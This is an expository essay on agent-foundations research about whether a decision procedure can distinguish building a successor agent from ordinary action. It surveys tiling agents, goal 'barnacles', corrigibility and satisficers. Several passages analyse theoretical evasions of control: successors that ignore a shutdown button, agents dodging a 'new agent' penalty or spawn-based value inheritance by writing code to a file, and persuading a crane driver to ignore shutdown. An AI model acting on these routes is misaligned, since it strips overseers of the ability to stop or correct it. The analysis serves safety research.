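# Telling the construction of an agent from ordinary action in a decision procedure

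## Agents that can build agents

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses acts in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program or an idealised reasoner that exists only on paper. Most formal accounts give the agent acts like moving a piece or lifting a box, but an agent with enough skill could also write a program that makes choices, assemble a machine to run it, or rewrite its own code. *Agent construction* is an act, or a series of acts, that results in a system that will choose acts of its own. An *ordinary action* doesn't create or alter such a system. The constructed agent is the builder's *successor*, or offspring. When an agent rewrites itself, the later version is also called its successor.

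The designer of a decision procedure for an agent that can build agents may think construction needs its own rule, because a successor, unlike a box the robot has moved, keeps acting after its builder has stopped checking. But such a rule works only if the procedure can identify which acts count as construction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff raised this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a technical paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It came up in a model small enough to work through by hand, and they set it aside by turning to agents that modify themselves.

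### A builder and its offspring

An agent, A1, has a goal G. Every outcome either satisfies G or fails to, and A1 has no preference among outcomes that satisfy it. The environment is deterministic, and A1 knows it completely. It contains parts from which A1 can assemble a computing agent, A0. Agents are numbered in reverse order of construction, so A0 is the last in the line, and an A2 may have built A1.

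For example, two registers, memory cells that hold one number each, both start at 0. Leaving them untouched is worth $0. If they end up holding two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12, that is worth $20, and any other contents cost $1000. The answer, 2 and 6, is easy to find, but the puzzle stands in for one that A1 cannot solve or would rather not. It helps to count filling both registers as a single act, since a 2 next to a leftover 0 would already cost $1000.

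A *criterion of action* is the condition an act must meet before the agent performs it. A0's criterion is strict: it performs an act only if it has a proof that the act leads to G. Let @b stand for the statement that the act b happens, and □0[φ] for the statement that A0's proof system contains a proof of φ. Then A0's design guarantees, for every act b open to it,

@b → □0[@b → G]

If b happens, A0 has a proof that b leads to G. In the register example, the proof is simple arithmetic. A0 can prove that writing 2 and 6 gives the right sum and product. It can't find such a proof for 3 and 5, whose product is 15, so it never writes them.

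In an abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares concede that nobody expects a working machine to run on proofs alone, but they defend proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time. This idealisation probably matters little for telling the construction of an agent from ordinary action. If an agent with complete knowledge and airtight proofs has trouble saying which of its acts are constructions, an agent with incomplete knowledge and less certain reasoning is unlikely to find it easier.

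A1 can read A0's design before deciding whether to build it, and some designs make this easy. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) splits its agents into a *suggester*, which searches for actions and for proofs about them, and a *verifier*, which checks each proof and lets the action through only if the proof is valid. The builder need not understand the suggester, which may be far cleverer than the builder or full of bugs. The builder only has to establish that no signal can reach the registers except through the verifier.

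1. If A1 builds A0, then any act that A0 performs is one that A0 has proved to lead to G.
2. What A0 has proved is true, so any act that A0 performs does lead to G.
3. If A0 performs no act at all, the registers stay at 0.
4. A0 either performs an act or performs none. Building A0 therefore leads either to G or to untouched registers.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff write ∅ for the second possibility, the *null outcome*, a harmless default in which the agent does not reach the goal and nothing important is disturbed. A1 concludes @A0 → (∅ ∨ G), where @A0 means that A1 builds A0 and ∨ means "or". In terms of money, A1 has shown that the result will be $20 or $0, not a loss of $1000.

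Two of these steps require more than they seem to. Step 2 infers that a statement is true because A0 has a proof of it. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, generally blocks this inference when builder and successor share a proof system. Step 3 is a claim about the whole building site. If A1 had taken parts for A0 from the circuit that keeps the registers at 0, an idle A0 would not be harmless, and A1 could not write ∅ for it.

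### From two rules to one

A0's criterion requires a proof of G, but A1's argument proves only "∅ or G". If A1 had to meet the same criterion, it would have to prove that A0 will succeed. In the register example, it could do so by showing that A0 tries every pair of whole numbers up to 12 and that some pair works. But the easiest way to show that some pair works is to produce 2 and 6, and then A1 might as well write them itself. If A1 cannot solve a puzzle, it probably cannot prove that A0 will solve it either.

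So the first version of the model gave the two agents different criteria:

- A0 performs b only with a proof of @b → G.
- A1 performs b only with a proof of @b → (∅ ∨ G).

The model already has one rule for acting on the registers and another for building, although it attaches each rule to an agent rather than to a kind of act. This works because A0 only writes numbers and A1 only builds A0. If A0 could also build agents, the arrangement would fail, because A0 could build a helper only by first proving that the helper will succeed. An agent that both writes numbers and builds helpers must either use the looser criterion for everything or have some way of distinguishing building from its other acts.

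Yudkowsky and Herreshoff took the first course and gave every agent the looser criterion. A1's reasoning goes through almost word for word. From A0's design, A1 now learns that

@A0 → for every b in Acts0: @b → □0[@b → (∅ ∨ G)]

where Acts0 is the set of acts open to A0. If A1 may trust A0's proofs, any act that A0 performs leads to ∅ or G. If A0 performs none, the outcome is ∅. Either way, building A0 leads to ∅ or G, and this is exactly what A1's own criterion requires. The condition that A1 must meet is now the same as the condition that A0 must meet, so an A2 can reason about A1 as A1 reasoned about A0, and an A3 about A2.

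The same rule covers ordinary action. Suppose A1 solves the puzzle and considers writing 2 and 6 itself. It can prove that doing so leads to G, and therefore to "∅ or G". A1 can apply the same test to writing numbers and to building A0 without having to distinguish between them.

The drawback of the looser criterion is that it permits acts that achieve nothing. A0 may overwrite each 0 with another 0, or dismantle itself, because both acts provably lead to ∅. The rule excludes the loss of $1000 but doesn't favour $20 over $0, so any preference for the $20 has to come from elsewhere, for instance from a suggester that looks for profitable acts first. That seems tolerable in the register world. If doing nothing were itself dangerous, ∅ would be the wrong symbol for that outcome, and the rule would need rebuilding.

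Fallenstein and Soares did rebuild it a year later, for agents that care about degrees of success. Their agents have a *fallback policy*, πfb, which supplies a default act for each observation o, and the agent departs from the default only with a proof of

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, πfb(o))

where EU is expected utility, the average value of the results weighted by their probabilities. The fallback policy is a descendant of ∅, and the two researchers suggest "do nothing" as a first choice for it. If doing nothing is worth $0, an act worth $20 passes, an act worth $0 passes as well, and an act that costs $1000 fails. To approve a successor, the builder shows that the successor's fallback policy is at least as good as its own, and that the successor will depart from that policy only for something no worse. Put together, these give the very inequality that the builder needs for any other act. The single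 rule therefore does not depend on the all-or-nothing goal of the 2013 model.

### What a builder should be able to do

A1 justifies building A0 by reasoning about every act that A0 might perform, without mentioning 2 or 6 or determining which act A0 will choose. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made this a requirement, which they called the *Vingean principle* after the novelist Vernor Vinge. It says that a builder must be able to trust its successor without predicting the successor's exact acts. This is because, according to the abstract that MIRI published, an agent able to predict a smarter successor in detail would already be as smart as the successor. *Vingean reflection*, an entry on the technical explanation website Arbital, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers could not work out its moves in advance, but they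 knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good grounds to believe that it was trying to win. In the formal models, the principle becomes a rule of grammar that lets a builder refer to its successor's acts only through a quantifier such as "for every act b". Fallenstein and Soares argue that expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, does not satisfy the principle, presumably because a maximiser would have to work out what its successor will do before it could evaluate building it.

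A builder should also be able to approve successors built like itself. This is the *tiling principle*, and the image is of floor tiles, where one design repeats without end. The first version of the register model fails here: its A0 could not have approved a second A0, except by proving that the second one would succeed. The version with a single criterion has at least the right form, since each agent in the chain meets the same condition as the one before. (The successor should also have the same goal, without a "barnacle", an extra requirement that its builder's goal did not contain.)

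Even if every successor has the right form, something else may be lost with each one. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose every successor must reason in a slightly weaker proof system than its builder. Starting from the seventh system in their series, the agent can justify only seven rewrites. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, treats tiling as a test of a whole design. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) he asks which properties survive if an agent and its successor both have them and the agent is free to rewrite itself. On this view, a design is in some sense no good if an agent built to it would choose to switch to another design. By Demski's account, this test rules out most existing decision theories.

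The third requirement, the *naturalistic principle*, bears most directly on how acts are sorted. Under it, an agent must judge building agents and changing itself by the same rule as any other act, because the agent and whatever it builds are parts of the same world as everything else. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates what the principle excludes with Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. He never has to think about himself, since he is trying to improve the state of the game and not his own brain. Separating the player from the game causes no problems for Alexei, because no button he presses can affect him.

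A1's environment contains parts of the same sort as those A1 consists of. If A1 plugs a spare processor into itself, an object in the outside world becomes part of the reasoner, and A1 needs some rule for judging that action. Under the naturalistic principle, A1 checks whether the action provably leads to ∅ or G, as it does for any other action. The principle forbids a *split criterion*, which would apply one condition to internal changes and another to acts on the outside world.

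### Replacing oneself

The model does not restrict where A1 puts A0. A1 may assemble A0 on the far side of the room and keep running beside it, or it may load A0's program into the hardware A1 is running on, replacing itself with A0. The second case would ordinarily be called *self-modification*, an act by which an agent changes its own program. In the proof, it still counts as building a successor, which then replaces the builder. In both cases A1 has to work out what will follow once a system with this design is running. If A1 overwrites itself, it also has to take into account that it cannot step in afterwards. This changes nothing in the register example, because A1's argument for building A0 did not rely on A1 doing anything later.

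In the later formal model of Fallenstein and Soares, an act specifies both what the agent does outside, such as moving a robot arm, and what internal state it will be in afterwards. Deciding to rewrite oneself is then an act like any other, and so is deciding to stay the same. They even count an agent that takes no action as one that rewrites itself into an identical agent. If staying the same is a rewrite, then every act leaves a successor behind, including writing 2 and 6 in the registers.

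*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) illustrates the same idea with Botworld, a simulated grid on which robots move about and can build other robots. It represents Botworld as a causal graph, a diagram of nodes and arrows that shows what influences what. Each robot gets a new node at every time step. A chain of arrows connects one node to the next, passing through an intermediate node for each tick of the robot's processor. An agent that controls a robot now can influence that robot's next node, and also the node of a new robot that it builds around a different processor. In either case the agent must prove that its act will make the later node run the intended program, and the proof does not depend on whether the later robot is "the same" robot. The strict version of the argument requires the agent to prove this with certainty. Soares then relaxes the requirement to allow for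 cosmic rays, breakdowns and rival agents, any of which may spoil the attempt.

Soares also defines what it means for one agent to construct another, which the register example leaves to common sense. An agent can construct a successor if one of its output nodes, the nodes it directly influences, is another agent node. This definition is precise enough for his theorem, but it would be less help to an agent trying to sort its own acts, because the person who draws the graph has already decided which nodes to treat as agents. His description of an agent node is also wide enough to include a thermostat, since it requires only inputs, outputs, and a fixed function of the inputs that determines what the node contributes to the outputs.

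A1 has no such diagram with the nodes marked. It has a room full of parts and many possible actions, and building A0 would take many small movements of those parts, much like building a shelf. This does not matter if one criterion covers every act, because A1 then only has to prove where its acts lead. But if a rule treats construction specially, A1 needs some way to tell which acts are construction before it can apply any test to them.

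## Reasons to judge construction by a separate rule

A separate rule for construction requires A1 to distinguish construction from ordinary action, so the rule should provide some benefit that justifies this extra step. The argument for the rule is that a successor may differ from its builder, either by pursuing goals beyond its builder's or by lacking a limit that constrained its builder.

### Barnacles

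Suppose A1 considers building A0′, a variant of A0 whose goal is "G and B". B is a barnacle, and it can be any extra requirement. A0′ performs an act b only with a proof of

@b → (∅ ∨ (G ∧ B))

where ∧ means "and". A1's argument for building A0 carries over with one added step. If A1 may trust the variant's proofs, any act that A0′ performs leads to ∅ or to G ∧ B. Whatever satisfies G ∧ B also satisfies G, so the act leads to ∅ or G, and A1 may build A0′. The added step holds whatever B is, even if B contradicts G.

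In the register example, two pairs of numbers, (2, 6) and (6, 2), have the sum 8 and the product 12. Let B be the requirement that the first number is odd. Neither pair meets it, so A0′ never finds a proof that lets it fill in a solution. For as long as it runs, it leaves the zeros unchanged or overwrites them with zeros. The result is certain to be $0, but A1's proof is still valid. A1 could discover the problem with a short argument about parity (two numbers that add up to 8 are both odd or both even, and two odd numbers can't have an even product), but the criterion doesn't require A1 to look for one.

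Other barnacles do less damage. If B requires the first number to be smaller than the second, (2, 6) remains and the successor can still earn $20. If B requires the first number to be greater than 4, (6, 2) remains. A successor with both requirements has no solution left. A line of agents could produce such a successor even if every builder's proof is sound. For example, an A2 with the plain goal G could build an A1 that also requires the smaller number to come first, and A1 could build an A0 that adds the requirement that the first number be above 4.

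Later agents can't easily remove a barnacle either. Once A1's goal is G ∧ B, it must prove that its successor will bring about ∅ or G ∧ B. A successor with the plain goal G might write (6, 2), which satisfies G but violates B, so A1 would have to reject it unless A1 could prove that the successor will pick the other pair. Extra requirements can therefore accumulate over successive agents.

The derivation is hard to fault, but it is a weaker argument for a special rule than it first appears. The criterion already permits acts that achieve nothing, and building a barnacled successor is another such act. It is a more wasteful one because the successor keeps idling and passes its requirement on to anything it builds. A rule about successors' goals would address only one of the ways to achieve nothing.

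A builder that compares expected utilities has less trouble. Suppose its successor will choose between a job worth $20 and a job worth $17, and only the $17 job involves an odd number. A successor that counts only money takes the $20 job. If its utility function also has a barnacle, a $5 bonus for odd numbers, the jobs score 20 and 22. The successor then takes the $17 job, and the builder, which counts only money, is $3 worse off. With a $2 bonus, the jobs score 20 and 19, so the successor still takes the $20 job and the builder loses nothing.

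An added term therefore leads to a worse result by the original goal whenever it changes a choice between jobs of different worth. If the builder sees one chance in ten that this choice will come up, the $5 bonus has an expected cost of 30 cents. That is enough to make the builder prefer a successor without the bonus, even without a rule about successors.

The criterion of Fallenstein and Soares, under which an agent departs from its fallback policy only for something at least as good, falls between these cases. It rules out a successor with the $5 bonus, which might accept an act that loses $3, because the builder could not prove that this successor would meet the criterion. But it allows a barnacle that only adds a condition, such as departing from the fallback only when the act is no worse in money *and* involves an odd number. A successor with this barnacle never does worse than the fallback,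 so the builder can approve it. To exclude it, the builder would have to compare it with the best available successor, and Fallenstein and Soares thought a full comparison of that kind was incompatible with the Vingean principle.

### Copying the goal word for word

A more direct cure is to require that every successor contain the builder's goal itself, symbol for symbol. A0′ would then fail, because "G and B" is a different goal from G. A1's criterion would have two parts:

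- A1 performs b only with a proof of @b → (∅ ∨ G).
- If b constructs an agent, A1 also needs a proof that this agent's goal is G.

To apply the second part, A1 must first decide whether an act constructs an agent, a question the single criterion avoided. A1 can't drop that condition and apply the rest to every act, because it would then no longer be allowed to solve the puzzle itself. Writing 2 and 6 puts two numbers in memory but doesn't produce a new system with the goal G.

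A1 also cannot apply the requirement to every device it assembles. It may want a small circuit that multiplies two numbers, which has no place for a goal. A1 could solder on a memory chip containing the text of G, which would satisfy a careless version of the rule without changing what the circuit does. The rule therefore has to specify which devices are agents and which part of an agent is its goal.

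Some helpers are also hard to classify as tools or agents. For example, A1 might want a program that searches for pairs of numbers with the product 12 and leaves the addition to A1. Under the single criterion, A1 can build this program if A1 proves that the program has no access to the registers. Under the literal-copy rule, A1 may build the program if it is classified as a tool, but not if it is classified as an agent, because its goal isn't G.

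One variant requires successors to share the builder's restrictions but not its goal. An agent acts only when it has a proof, in a given system, that the act is safe, and it never creates an agent without these same restrictions. This is appealing partly because it might get around the Löbian obstacle. It doesn't prevent barnacles, since a successor can keep every restriction and add more. It could also be harmful in the long run, because if the restriction names a proof system, no descendant may ever switch to a better one. The phrase "creates an agent" also still needs a definition.

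Both proposals also assume that a goal or restriction stays fixed once someone has copied it into an agent. This is doubtful if the agent can act on the outside world to get the same effect as editing that goal or restriction.

### A shutdown button that successors ignore

A successor that lacks one of its builder's limits can do more harm than one that does nothing. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though most goals would give it an incentive to resist. Their test case is an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. They add that it should build other agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.

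The reason for this last demand is that people press the button to stop what the system is doing. If the system has spread its work over a dozen programs that don't respond to the button, the work will continue after pressing it has stopped one machine.

Soares and colleagues considered a special rule for construction, a penalty in the agent's utility function for building new agents without shutdown buttons. They found it unsatisfactory, along with similar penalties for deception and for blocking access to the button. In the case of deception, they object that an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers, if penalized for "deception", will search for ways of influencing them that the definition doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns the bread. The objection seems to carry over largely unchanged to construction. An agent that would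 gain from unstoppable helpers, but is penalized for building "new agents", has a reason to look for helpers that don't meet the definition. Such a penalty is therefore less useful when the line between agents and other devices is less certain.

What they examined instead was a way of combining two utility functions. U_N describes the normal goal, and U_S rewards a proper shutdown. The agent performs a first act, a, then observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. If shutdown pays too little, the agent has an incentive to prevent the press; if it pays too much, the agent has an incentive to bring the press about. To balance the two cases, they add a correction to U_S whenever someone presses the button:

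f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

where E stands for the expected value. After this correction, the agent expects the same utility from a given act whether or not the press comes.

They were aware of the problem of successors when they set this up. U_S can't depend only on whether the original hardware switches off, they note, so they let it depend on the first act too, which may have been the construction of something that can't be stopped. Their example is an agent about to start a building project, for which it will write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It can write software that brings the machines to a safe halt when someone presses the button, or software that ignores the button and is slightly cheaper. With invented numbers, the choice looks like this:

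| | Machinery obeys the button | Machinery ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Expected U_N if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Expected U_S if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 99 | 1,100 |
| U_S plus correction | 99 | 100 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button. The penalty of 1,000 has no effect because the correction grows by the same amount, and a penalty of a million would have no effect either. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the agent won't accept any loss to its normal goal, however small, to make its successors obey the button.

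In the example, U_S already assigns a terrible value to machinery that won't stop, but the balancing term cancels the difference, so the failure doesn't come from poor recognition of successors. Co-author Stuart Armstrong had another version of the technique that avoids this failure, but it still leads agents to behave as if they held false beliefs, for instance by accepting bad gambles.

A flat prohibition on disobedient successors would at least not cancel out. But it would raise a question that Soares and colleagues leave open: how much time and effort should an agent spend on keeping its shutdown behaviour intact? In the table, the answer is none. An agent that spends whatever it takes may use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. A separate rule for construction would have to set an amount in between, and having a separate rule would not make that amount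 easier to find.

A later design suggests that an agent can have an incentive to keep its own safety features without an explicit ban on removing them. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) adds a safety layer to a utility maximiser and proves that the layer works as intended in a large set of non-hostile worlds. The resulting agents have an incentive to protect key elements of the layer. Holtman acknowledges that forces in a hostile world may still be strong enough to break it. An incentive to protect its own layer also does not by itself give an agent a motive to install one in a crane.

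### Agents that settle for enough

A *maximiser* always takes the option with the highest expected utility. A *satisficer* stops looking once its expected utility reaches a set level. If it values each paperclip at 1 and its target is 9, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips. This makes it look like a safer design, because it has no reason to turn the rest of the universe into paperclips. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that the limit is unlikely to last in an agent that can rewrite itself:

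1. A maximiser of U always picks the option with the highest expected U, while an otherwise equivalent satisficer sometimes picks a lesser one. A world with the maximiser in it therefore has at least as much expected U as a world with the satisficer.
2. If a plan would reach the target in the hands of a satisficer, it would also reach the target in the hands of a maximiser.
3. The plan may be complicated, whereas becoming a maximiser may be simple for an agent that can edit its own code.
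4. Becoming a maximiser is then the easier way to reach the target.

Armstrong allows an exception for worlds in which other agents punish maximisers. A commenter on the post adds that a satisficer could just as well build a maximiser, for instance if it can't modify its own code. The target of 9 would still apply, but only to the builder.

Steps 1 and 2 show that the satisficer may become a maximiser, but not that it will. Every option above the target is equally acceptable to it, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't include a way to break the tie. Armstrong's conclusion depends on the agent preferring whatever is easiest. That is plausible for a machine with limited time, but a designer could choose another tie-breaker.

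A commenter called BruceyB gave a stronger case, in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer whose target is 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she will accept the 9, so her expected result is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, below her target. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it.

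Even this depends on Sally deciding one move at a time. If she could choose a whole strategy before the toss ("refuse the 9 and take the 10"), she would reach an expected 9 without changing her code, as commenters on the post point out. She would also be playing exactly like a maximiser, so the limit would be gone for this game whether or not she changed her code.

The limit is fragile because it is only part of how the satisficer chooses. Its utility function still assigns more utility to more paperclips, so the satisficer rates a successor with the same utility function but no stopping rule at least as highly as a copy of itself.

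A limit on an agent's impact, which requires each of its acts to change the world only a little, may have a similar problem. An agent can write a short program, which changes very little, and the program can then make its own choices and change a great deal. If those changes count as effects of the program's acts, the builder has stayed within its limit at every step. Whether the limit holds depends on how far the measure follows an act's consequences, especially through another system's decisions.

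### Writing the limit into the outcome

These examples suggest a reply that needs no special rule. A limit that describes the permitted results, regardless of who or what produces them, covers successors without having to identify them. G already works this way in the register model, where the wrong numbers cost $1000 whether A1, A0 or a loose wire produces them.

A commenter on Armstrong's post proposes the same remedy for satisficers. The utility is 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This gives the agent a good reason not to release a paperclip maximiser, which would soon push the number past 11. It doesn't need to know whether the thing it is about to switch on is an agent or a very productive factory.

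The same commenter points out that the agent would be indifferent between staying as it is and becoming a maximiser if the function only stopped rising at 9, because further paperclips would then neither raise nor lower utility. The upper limit therefore matters. Armstrong answers that an agent with a limited utility function is simply a maximiser of that function, and the two agree that they are arguing about words. His original post also mentions a practical drawback. An agent that maximises a bounded function may spend enormous effort recounting its paperclips, since every recount makes it slightly more certain of the total. The limit on paperclips now applies to successors, but limiting the effort spent on meeting it would require another condition on outcomes.

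This remedy works well when someone can describe the forbidden result without saying who caused it, and when the builder can work out how its successors will affect that result. It also requires that nothing else in the design cancels the condition. The remedy can fail, as it did in the building site case, where U_S was a condition on outcomes, including successors' conduct, and the agent still wrote software that ignored the button.

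For shutdown, one might require that when someone presses the button, everything on the site comes to a safe halt. That covers the cranes, the software and a conveyor belt without anyone having to decide which of them are agents, but someone still has to define a safe halt. Soares and colleagues ask whether the agent should let go of its heavy machinery at once, which could endanger people nearby, or take apart everything it has begun to build, which would keep some of its parts active for hours or days. A theory of agency wouldn't help much with these difficult questions about building sites.

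Limits on how an agent acts are harder to translate into conditions on outcomes. The rule that an agent must tell no lies might become "there should be as few lies as possible", but then the agent has a reason to tell one lie that prevents two others. The rule that an agent must ask a person before it acts is also hard to translate. "Nothing happens without a person's approval" is too broad because it covers events such as rain. "Nothing that I have built does anything without approval" is still too broad because it would stop a thermostat from switching on the heating. The designer presumably means that no *agent* built by this one should act without approval, but that condition contains the distinction it was supposed to make unnecessary.

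### Inheritance by definition

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a proof that deals with limits of this kind and with agents that can create others. It replaces an AI assistant's single utility function with five, which reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch within reach, telling the truth, having little impact and, last, doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that a gain on the task can't make up for acting without approval, lying or causing a large impact.

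The assistant plays a game of several rounds with a human overseer. In each round it can shut itself off, act directly, or propose an act and wait for approval. One available act is *spawn*, which starts a new process with a program, set of weights or prompt that the assistant supplies. Nayebi's definition of a corrigible assistant requires every process it spawns to also be corrigible in all later rounds.

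The main theorem for this game limits the probability that the assistant will, at any point, act without approval (which includes shutting itself off), lie or take a step with too much impact:

Pr(failure) ≤ ε · C_Δ · C_T

Here ε combines the errors in the learned utilities with the errors in the assistant's planning, C_Δ shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow, and C_T grows quickly with the number of rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, where each round counts 10% less than the one before, C_T is about 17 for ten rounds and about 340,000 for a hundred. The theorem is therefore of little use for a long series of successors unless the errors are very small.

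In this formula, failure means failure by the assistant itself, and no step of the proof concerns a spawned process. Nayebi ensures that descendants behave well by defining *spawn* so that the new process inherits all five utilities verbatim. This definition applies the literal-copy rule to a whole set of values and is a premise of the proof.

The premise is reasonable, and one could apply the theorem separately to each copy, provided that the copy's errors are as small as the original's and its overseer is as attentive. But the formula has no term for the number of copies. If each of 500 copies had a failure probability of at most 0.001, adding these up would give an upper limit of 0.5 on the probability that at least one copy fails.

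Nayebi also argues for copying values instead of inspecting each new agent. No program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever do something catastrophic. For any computer program P, one can construct an agent that runs P, commits a catastrophic act if P halts, and otherwise does nothing. A program that could judge every agent correctly could therefore tell whether any P halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Nayebi concludes that general oversight soon becomes impossible without inheritance of values.

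This may be the best argument so far for treating construction differently, but it doesn't affect A1 very much. A1 only needs a proof about the one design it is considering, not an inspector that is right about every conceivable agent. If it finds no proof, it doesn't build, so it will turn down some harmless designs. But a design with a simple verifier between the reasoning and the registers can still pass, however unpredictable the reasoning is. Nayebi lists restricting agents to a checkable class as one option, but sets it aside because people are unlikely to accept it in practice. Nayebi instead suggests checking an agent's behaviour for a fixed number of steps, which a computer can do in a reasonable time.

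Construction is easy to identify under the inheritance rule in Nayebi's game because the designer has put an act named *spawn* on the list of acts. Another example of a listed act is *write*. If the assistant writes an agent's code to a file and another process later runs it, this creates a new agent without using *spawn*, and nothing in the definition gives that agent the five utilities. The low-impact utility might not prevent this, because it compares the assistant's expectations just before and just after a single step, and a file that nobody has run yet has changed very little. Approval is a better safeguard because an assistant that meets the theorem's conditions without error waits for permission before every act, including writing. The overseer can therefore inspect the file first, but has to work out whether it contains an agent.

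## Hard cases for the idea of construction

An overseer who finds an agent's code in a file has to work out which act, if any, constructed that agent. The assistant that left the file may have written the code line by line, copied it from a library, or searched for any program that scores well on a test. A separate rule for construction needs a definition of construction that settles such cases.

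Four definitions are worth trying. The names are for convenience, and the grouping doesn't come from the literature.

- *Assembly*: an act constructs an agent if it puts parts together into a new system that chooses.
- *Influence*: an act constructs an agent if it changes what some later chooser will do.
- *Kinship*: an act constructs an agent if it produces a chooser that resembles the actor or descends from it.
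- *Reliance*: an act constructs an agent if the actor's reason for it includes a claim about whatever some system will choose. In A1's proof, this is the line that begins "for every b in Acts0".

A definition of construction can leave out an act that the rule was meant to cover (a missed construction) or include one that it wasn't meant to cover (a false alarm). The effects of these errors depend on the purpose of the rule. A lenient rule, as in the first version of the register model, lets A1 build a helper with a proof of "∅ or G", while its other acts need a proof of G. If A1 misses a construction under this rule, it has to prove that the helper will succeed, which it usually can't do. A false alarm allows an act that may achieve nothing. A strict rule adds requirements for the new agent, such as having its builder's exact goal or obeying the same shutdown button. Under a strict rule,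 a missed construction allows an agent to be built without being checked, while a false alarm blocks a harmless act.

| Case | Assembly | Influence | Kinship | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last of a thousand steps in building A0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if A1 can't predict A0 |
| Making a thermostat | Only if thermostats choose | Yes, if anyone reacts to the warmth | No | No, if its maker knows what it will do |
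| Publishing a design that others build | No | Yes | Only if the design resembles the publisher's | Only if the publisher is counting on the result |
| Hiring or persuading an existing agent | No | Yes | No | Usually |
| Altering an existing agent | No | Yes | Only if the result resembles the actor | Only if the actor can't predict the result |
| Leaving oneself a note | No | Yes | Only if a later self counts as a product | Depends on the note |
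| Running a search that happens to yield a goal-directed program | Yes, in hindsight | Yes | Only by chance, or by a broad reading of descent | No |
| Doing nothing, so that one's later self acts | No | Depends on the comparison | Only if a later self counts as a product | Yes |

### A thousand movements

In the 2013 model, the statement that A1 builds A0 may stand for a huge conjunction of motor acts. If the work takes a thousand movements, m1 to m1000, then

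@A0 ↔ (@m1 ∧ @m2 ∧ … ∧ @m1000)

The first movement might pick up a screw and the last might connect the battery. A conjunction is true only if all its parts are true, so no single movement has to be the construction. But if A1 applies the assembly definition to one movement at a time, only m1000 qualifies, because nothing that chooses exists before it.

A rule that applies only at m1000 is easy to avoid, even by accident. Suppose A0 runs on a solar panel, and A1 finishes mounting the panel at night. Each of A1's 999 movements has left a heap of inert parts, and A0 starts working when the sun rises. The rule therefore has to cover whole series of movements. But if A1 also built a shelf that night, the movements for the shelf and for A0 together also form a series that ends in a working A0. A1's plan determines which movements belong to the construction, but A1 may change its plan, so whether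 the first 500 movements belong to a construction can depend on what A1 decides next week.

Under the single criterion, A1 has to show before m1 that picking up the screw leads to ∅ or G, whether it then finishes A0 or stops halfway. This may take some work, since a half-built A0 with a loose wire across the registers could cost $1000. But A1 doesn't have to find the movement at which an agent comes into existence.

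The assembly definition also leaves out agents that A1 uses or affects without putting them together. If a strict rule requires every new agent to obey the shutdown button, A1 can publish the blueprint of a machine that has no button and let someone else build it. If the rule protects the goal, A1 can build A0 with the plain goal G, pass the test, and later add an extra requirement to A0, since altering an agent doesn't count as assembling one. The definition also makes a lenient rule oddly narrow. A1 would need only a proof of "∅ or G" to build a mathematician to work on the register puzzle, but to hire one it would need a proof that she will solve the puzzle.

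A thermostat counts as an agent on Soares's broad description, so a test based on that description would raise a false alarm when A1 builds one. A rule that every successor must obey the button would then require A1 to add an extra wire, and a rule that allows only literal copies of A1 would forbid the thermostat altogether.

### Everyone an act affects

The influence definition covers the blueprint, the altered agent and the hired mathematician, but also almost everything else. Suppose a person checks the registers and pays out the $20 if the numbers are right. When A1 writes 2 and 6, it changes what this person does, so even the standard example of an ordinary action becomes a construction. Under a strict rule, A1 would have to show that the person paying has the goal G or obeys the shutdown button. Under a lenient rule, nearly every act would get the looser criterion, which is close to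 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's single rule.

One repair is to count an act as construction only if it changes how a chooser would respond to the same observation. The person who pays out the $20 would always have paid on seeing the right numbers, so A1 has changed only what she observes. Likewise, a note that gives the answer as 2 and 6 changes only what A1's later self observes.

It is unclear how this repair applies to persuasion. A person who has heard a convincing argument may answer the same question differently a year later. If her memories are part of her, her way of responding has changed, but if they are among the things she observes, only her observations have changed. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes the second view of memory in its formal model. If the repaired definition does the same, A1 can talk a crane driver into ignoring the shutdown signal without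 constructing anything, even though a rule about shutdown ought to prevent A1 from doing this.

The best case for a definition this broad comes from an example in *Embedded Agency*. An AI system has the task of satisfying people's preferences, and a drug exists that makes people want only more of the drug. The system has a motive to hand it out, since people who want only one thing are easier to satisfy. In doing so, the system builds nothing and hires nobody, but it changes the choices of the people it is supposed to serve. The assembly definition excludes this case, while the influence definition includes it, even in the repaired form, as long as a changed preference counts as a changed way of responding.

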